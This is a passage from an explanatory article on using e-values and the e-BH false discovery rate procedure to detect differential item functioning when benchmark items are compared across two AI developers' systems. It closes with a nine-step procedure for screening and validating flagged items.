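Two analyses of an item might each give an e-value of 10. If they use independent data, the analyst can multiply the values and get 100. If their dependence is unknown, the product may not be a valid e-value. The average is always valid, but here it is still 10. So agreement between the analyses adds nothing unless the analyst has reason to believe that their errors are independent.

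Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, used e-values to test many hypotheses at once. Their *e-BH* procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false flags among all flags. With $m$ items and a limit of $\alpha$, it flags the $k$ items with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them reach

$$\frac{m}{k\,\alpha}$$

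With 400 items and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, an item flagged alone must have an e-value of at least 8,000, while ten items flagged together must each have at least 800. The procedure is the e-value counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for p-values, but its guarantee holds under any dependence between the items.

Huang and Goretzko applied e-BH to DIF in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in DIF Detection With e-Values* (2026). They simulated tests that measured more than one ability and tests with groups of related questions, both of which violate the assumptions of an ordinary DIF analysis. E-BH produced substantially fewer false flags than Benjamini-Hochberg or Holm's method, a stepwise correction that controls the family-wise error rate. The p-value methods' false-flag rates rose with sample size, while e-BH's stayed stable. E-BH was still fairly competitive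 at finding real DIF. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) shows that a refined version can find significantly more real effects with the same guarantee, which implies that the plain procedure is more conservative than necessary.

E-values don't help when the groups are small. With six systems on each side, there are 924 ways to distribute six passes among the twelve systems. An e-value based on these arrangements that treats both directions equally can't exceed 462, even if all six passes come from one developer's systems. e-BH would flag nothing unless at least 18 of the 400 items split this way, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with exact p-values has the same minimum.

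The guarantee covers dependence between items but not between systems, so an analyst who treats 120 runs of six chatbots as independent test-takers does not get valid e-values.

Ren, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that e-values can also merge the lists of different procedures. Suppose two procedures each keep the false discovery rate at 5% and flag ten of 400 items. Each procedure gives its flagged items an e-value of 800 and the rest zero, and the two e-values for each item are then averaged. If the lists are identical, the ten flagged items still average 800, and e-BH returns them with the same 5% limit. If only six items are on both lists, those six average 800 and the other eight flagged items average 400. e-BH then flags nothing at a 5% limit, but all 14 at 10%. Agreement between the procedures never gives a stronger guarantee than either one had alone, because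 they might share an error.

### A procedure for twelve systems

The following steps suit a comparison of two developers with six systems each. They involve choosing which items to read with one lenient screen, then looking for evidence whose errors differ from the screen's.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the groups, the kinds of request, the matching score and the threshold. Count different sampling settings of one model as one system, and note which models are closely related. Withdraw any flag that appears only after a change to this plan, and keep it as an idea to test on later systems.

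2. Run every item five times on each system and record whether the system passed most of the runs. Withdraw a flag if it depends on a system that passed three runs and failed two, or the reverse, and would disappear if that system had gone the other way.

3. Set aside items with fewer than three passes or fewer than three fails, because they can't reach the threshold in the next step. Report them as untestable, not as fair. *Specialty-associated differences in intensive care unit rotation exit examination performance* did something similar in a study of doctors' exam results, requiring five right and five wrong answers in every group and labelling the other items "not stably estimable". With six systems per developer, no item could meet that stricter requirement.

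4. Sort the systems into two bands by their score on the other items of the same kind, and shuffle the developer labels within each band. Flag an item if at most 20% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one. If 100 fair items are testable, this produces up to 20 false flags. Recalculate the score without the flagged items, and withdraw a flag if the gap disappears or changes direction.

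5. Repeat the screen after regrouping the systems at random, keeping related models together. This is a negative control. If many regroupings produce as many flags as the real developers do, withdraw the claim that the developers differ and use the list only as a reading order. If the twelve systems form six pairs of related models, three pairs per developer, there are only ten possible groupings, so even the most favourable result could occur by chance one time in ten.

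6. Leave out one set of related models at a time. If a gap disappears without one of them, withdraw the flag against the developer and report the result as a peculiarity of those models.

7. Have a judge from a third developer regrade the responses to the flagged items, and have a person read every response on which the judges disagree. If the corrected grades close the gap, withdraw the flag against the prompt and correct the scoring rule for all systems.

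8. Mix the flagged items with an equal number of unflagged ones and give them to an expert without the results. Ask the expert to note any faults and to predict which developer each item favours. With 20 flagged items, guessing would give about ten correct predictions, and 15 or more only 2% of the time. If the expert finds no fault in an item and the predictions are no better than guessing, withdraw the claim that the item is faulty and keep it in the score.

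9. Run the remaining flagged items on the next models that either developer releases. If the gap reverses, withdraw the flag. If it points the same way, keep the flag, but remove or rewrite the item only if someone has identified a specific fault in the prompt, the translation or the grading.
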